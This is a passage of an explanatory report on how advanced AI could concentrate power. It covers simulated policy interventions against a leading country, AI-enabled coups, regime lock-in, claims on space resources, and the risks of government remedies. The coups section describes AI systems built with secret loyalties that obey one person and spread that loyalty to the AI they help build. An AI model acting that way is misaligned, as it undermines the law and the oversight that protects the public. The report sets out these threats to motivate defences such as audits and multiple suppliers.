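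Other countries therefore have reason to act before the leader is far ahead. But at that stage they can't be sure the lead will last, and by acting they might lose a valuable trading partner for nothing.

### RAND's experiment with late intervention

Sytsma used RAND's model of a leader and a follower to test what a follower could still do after falling well behind. Sytsma took the 2,024 simulated runs in which the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's. In each run, Sytsma introduced a package of policies when the gap first reached 5-fold and kept it in place until year 20.

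One package, "full-stack denial", combines tight controls on advanced chips with restrictions on supply chains and on building infrastructure. It aims to slow both the leader's research and the growth of its data centres. The other package, "ecosystem containment", tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through shared technical standards, rules for government purchases and limits on access to platforms. In the model, each package changes several parameters:

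| What changes in the model | Full-stack denial | Ecosystem containment |
|---|---|---|
| How much using AI improves technology (β) | falls 20% | falls 10% |
| How much better technology widens the use of AI (ρ) | no change | falls 20% |
| How much income speeds up hardware building (μ) | falls 20% | no change |
| How strongly scarce hardware holds back use (τ) | rises 40% | no change |
| How the technology gap feeds itself or shrinks (λx) | falls by 0.04 | no change |
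| How the deployment gap shrinks (λz) | no change | falls by 0.02 |
| How the hardware gap shrinks (λh) | falls by 0.02 | no change |

These are the medium versions. The changes are half as large in the weak versions and one and a half times as large in the strong versions. The next table shows the results separately for runs with an intelligence explosion (a positive λx) and runs without one.

| Intelligence explosion? | Package | Strength | Runs kept below 100-fold until year 20 | Average delay in the other runs | Runs that ended below 50-fold |
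|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Denial | Weak | 3.0% | 0.4 years | 0.7% |
| Yes | Denial | Medium | 6.2% | 0.9 years | 3.9% |
| Yes | Denial | Strong | 11.5% | 1.3 years | 8.0% |
| Yes | Containment | Weak | 0.3% | 0.0 years | 0.0% |
| Yes | Containment | Medium | 0.6% | 0.0 years | 0.0% |
| Yes | Containment | Strong | 0.8% | 0.1 years | 0.0% |
| No | Denial | Weak | 30.1% | 2.6 years | 21.7% |
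| No | Denial | Medium | 67.5% | 4.9 years | 60.2% |
| No | Denial | Strong | 92.8% | 6.9 years | 85.5% |
| No | Containment | Weak | 9.6% | 0.4 years | 0.0% |
| No | Containment | Medium | 14.5% | 0.8 years | 1.2% |
| No | Containment | Strong | 19.3% | 1.3 years | 8.4% |

Denial usually works when the lead comes from reinvesting income in hardware, because it weakens several parts of that loop at once. It rarely works during an intelligence explosion, when the leader's better AI directly helps it build better AI. Containment does little in either case. The results without an explosion come from only about 80 runs, so reporting them with decimals overstates their certainty.

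The poor results during an explosion also depend on Sytsma's assumption that even strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06. The simulation drew positive values of λx up to 0.50, so a cut of 0.06 could turn only about 12% of them negative. A policy that slowed the leader's research much more would do better in the model, but there is no evidence on whether any real policy could slow it that much.

Sytsma also varied when the intervention began. During an explosion, strong denial succeeded in about 25% of runs if it started early, but the success rate fell quickly as the gap grew. Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the runs with an explosion better than those without one, where strong denial worked about equally well across the early starting points and, at the 5-fold gap, succeeded three times as often as weak denial.

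A 5-fold gap would already put the largest countries above half of world output, with the United States at 62.5% and China just over 50%. A run counts as a success if the gap stays below 100-fold, which for the United States would mean any share below 97%. The experiment therefore tests whether a follower can prevent almost total dominance, and its results don't show that any package would bring a leader back below half.

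In the model, these policies also have no downside for the follower, and the leader doesn't retaliate. A real follower whose income per person was a fifth of the leader's might have little left that the leader needed.

### Armies and ministries that need few people

A dominant state's own people might restrain it even if other countries can't. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI could remove this check. They think that the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of frontier AI projects, and that a coup could succeed even in an established democracy.

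The number of people a plot needs has always been a protection against it. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 soldiers, and each has an independent 1% chance of refusing and raising the alarm. The chance that nobody does is about 0.004%. If 1,000 copies of one AI system replace the soldiers, their choices are no longer independent, so if one copy would obey the order, they all would.

Davidson and colleagues identify three dangers. First, a leader could openly make an AI workforce loyal to one person instead of to the law. Second, someone could give AI systems a secret loyalty. 80,000 Hours adds that these systems could pass that loyalty on to the AI systems they help build, until it reached the army. Third, a few people could have sole access to AI that is better than any human at designing weapons, planning, persuasion and hacking, and use it to gain power until they could stage a coup.

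To reduce these dangers, Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to forbid such uses, audit their models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several groups. They also want governments to buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers. If three companies each supplied a third of an army's AI, a secret loyalty in one company's models would not be enough to control the whole army.

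Relying on one supplier would also make that supplier harder to restrain. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* reports that the Pentagon was using Anthropic's Claude model in operations in Iran at the same time as it labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon could eventually have switched to other developers. A government with only one possible supplier would have to either tolerate the company or shut down part of its own army or tax office.

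The government could also come to depend on AI companies for money. 80,000 Hours imagines a scenario where automation has displaced so many workers that AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. Officials would then have a financial reason to serve those companies. Elections might continue, but policy could change substantially between them.

### How long a regime could last

Dictators die, and their successors often change course. AI might remove this check on power too. In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of goals and to build institutions that pursued them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, whether or not anyone would choose to do so. They call this lock-in.

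Part of the argument is that computers can copy information reliably. Constitutions and scriptures have helped institutions last for centuries, but each generation reads them differently. A regime could instead store a copy of an AI system it trusts and regularly replace its AI staff with fresh copies, so that their goals never drifted. Storing the copies would be the easy part. If a regime keeps ten and each has an independent 1% chance of damage in a given year, the chance of losing all ten that year is one in 10²⁰.

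The institution would also have to survive every other threat. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, its risk of collapse could be no higher than about one in 1.4 million each year. Identical copies would share any mistake in the original, and they would have to apply old goals to situations nobody foresaw when setting them.

A regime with just over half of world output would also face the risk of outside rivals, so lock-in would be harder for it than for a regime that ruled the whole world. Holden Karnofsky had argued that this century could settle the very long-run future, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* he named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of that case. He called an earlier discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and said it had no detailed technical report behind it. *AGI and lock-in* develops the argument at much greater length but can't test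 it on any real institution.

Advanced AI could also help keep power divided. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that two countries could build a treaty into their automated armies in a way each could verify. If such commitments worked, a smaller country would not have to trust a larger one's promises. But the two countries would have to agree to the treaty before the larger one was strong enough to refuse it.

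### First claims in space

A leader might keep its position without controlling anyone, by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. Forethought points out that less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. An economy that captured the rest could in principle grow about a billionfold if materials didn't run short.

In that essay, Tom Davidson considers what happens when growth ends. Suppose better technology has raised the United States to 90% of world output. Eventually it reaches the limits of technology, and other countries catch up. If everyone must live on Earth's resources, the US share then falls back. But if the United States claims 90% of the solar system's resources while it is ahead, it keeps them after losing its technological lead.

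This can be written as:

Leader's final share = (e + c × S) / (1 + S)

Here e is the leader's share of output on Earth, c is its share of output in space, and S is the size of the space economy relative to Earth's. If the leader has fallen back to 25% of output on Earth but has 90% in space, it has half of all output once S reaches 0.625. As S becomes very large, the leader's share of all output approaches c, regardless of its share on Earth.

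The size of c is much less clear. Davidson notes that a country with 60% of world output might be able to claim only 60% of the new resources, especially if other countries saw that letting it take everything would leave them powerless. In that case, space resources would make an existing lead permanent but would not create one.

The first country to build industry in space could take far more than its share of output if that industry multiplied quickly. The table covers a case in which two countries start equally large industries in space at different times, both industries grow at the same rate, and each country keeps whatever it reaches first.

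| Industry in space doubles every | Leader's share with a six-month head start | Leader's share with a two-year head start |
|---|---|---|
| month | 98% | over 99.99% |
| year | 59% | 80% |
| five years | 52% | 57% |

The first mover takes nearly everything only if its head start lasts for several doublings. Being in space first might also help it stay ahead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that latecomers would still have to lift their equipment out of Earth's gravity, while an industry already established in space could interfere from above.

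The closest historical parallel is the conquest of land. Russia grew about 50-fold in area between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours. It is still powerful largely because of that territory, although it lost its technological advantage long ago. But Russia conquered places where people lived, whereas a country could take over the asteroids without attacking anyone, so others would have less justification for using force to stop it.

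Clear law could give other countries more reason to stop one actor from seizing resources in space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from claiming territory in space, but countries disagree about whether someone who mines an asteroid may keep what they extract. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that if a grab for exclusive control plainly broke international law, other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could. Countries would also find it easier to agree on rules now, before anyone knows who would benefit from having no rules.

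### When the remedy creates a new dominant actor

A government strong enough to restrain a dominant firm might become the dominant actor itself. Seizing the firm is the fastest remedy, but it transfers the concentration to the government without reducing it. Suppose an American company produces 40% of world output and the rest of the country another 15%. If the government seizes the company, it directly controls 40% of world output and has legal authority over 55%. If it instead splits the company into five equal competitors, each produces 8%.

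Weaker government powers carry a similar risk. 80,000 Hours warns that closer government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. The Center for American Progress describes how a president who secretly decided who could use new models might give only one party access before an election, or hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to licensing in general because it expects each new administration to use licenses for political ends.

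The June 2026 order had few safeguards against this. The government didn't publish it, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* notes that the order wasn't based on formal testing or an agreed threshold, and that the government's existing quarrel with Anthropic made its motives hard to judge. Conner (2026) reported in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration completed a "voluntary framework" for frontier models in August but still hadn't released it in October.

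Rozenshtein leaves open whether frontier AI should need licences, but thinks Congress must set standards and a process if the government is to switch models on and off. The Center for American Progress accepts that the government may sometimes need to block a model, and also wants Congress to set the rules. Its proposals include temporary restrictions, public disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress. These would make abuse harder, but review takes time, which a fast-growing company could use to get further ahead.

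Some precautions don't require giving any government such strong powers. 80,000 Hours suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States, protecting whistleblowers, and giving legislators and independent auditors access to the best AI when it is too dangerous to release widely. These measures would let many people notice and resist a grab for power. They would be much easier to introduce while several developers and countries are still closely matched, because a dominant actor could refuse them.
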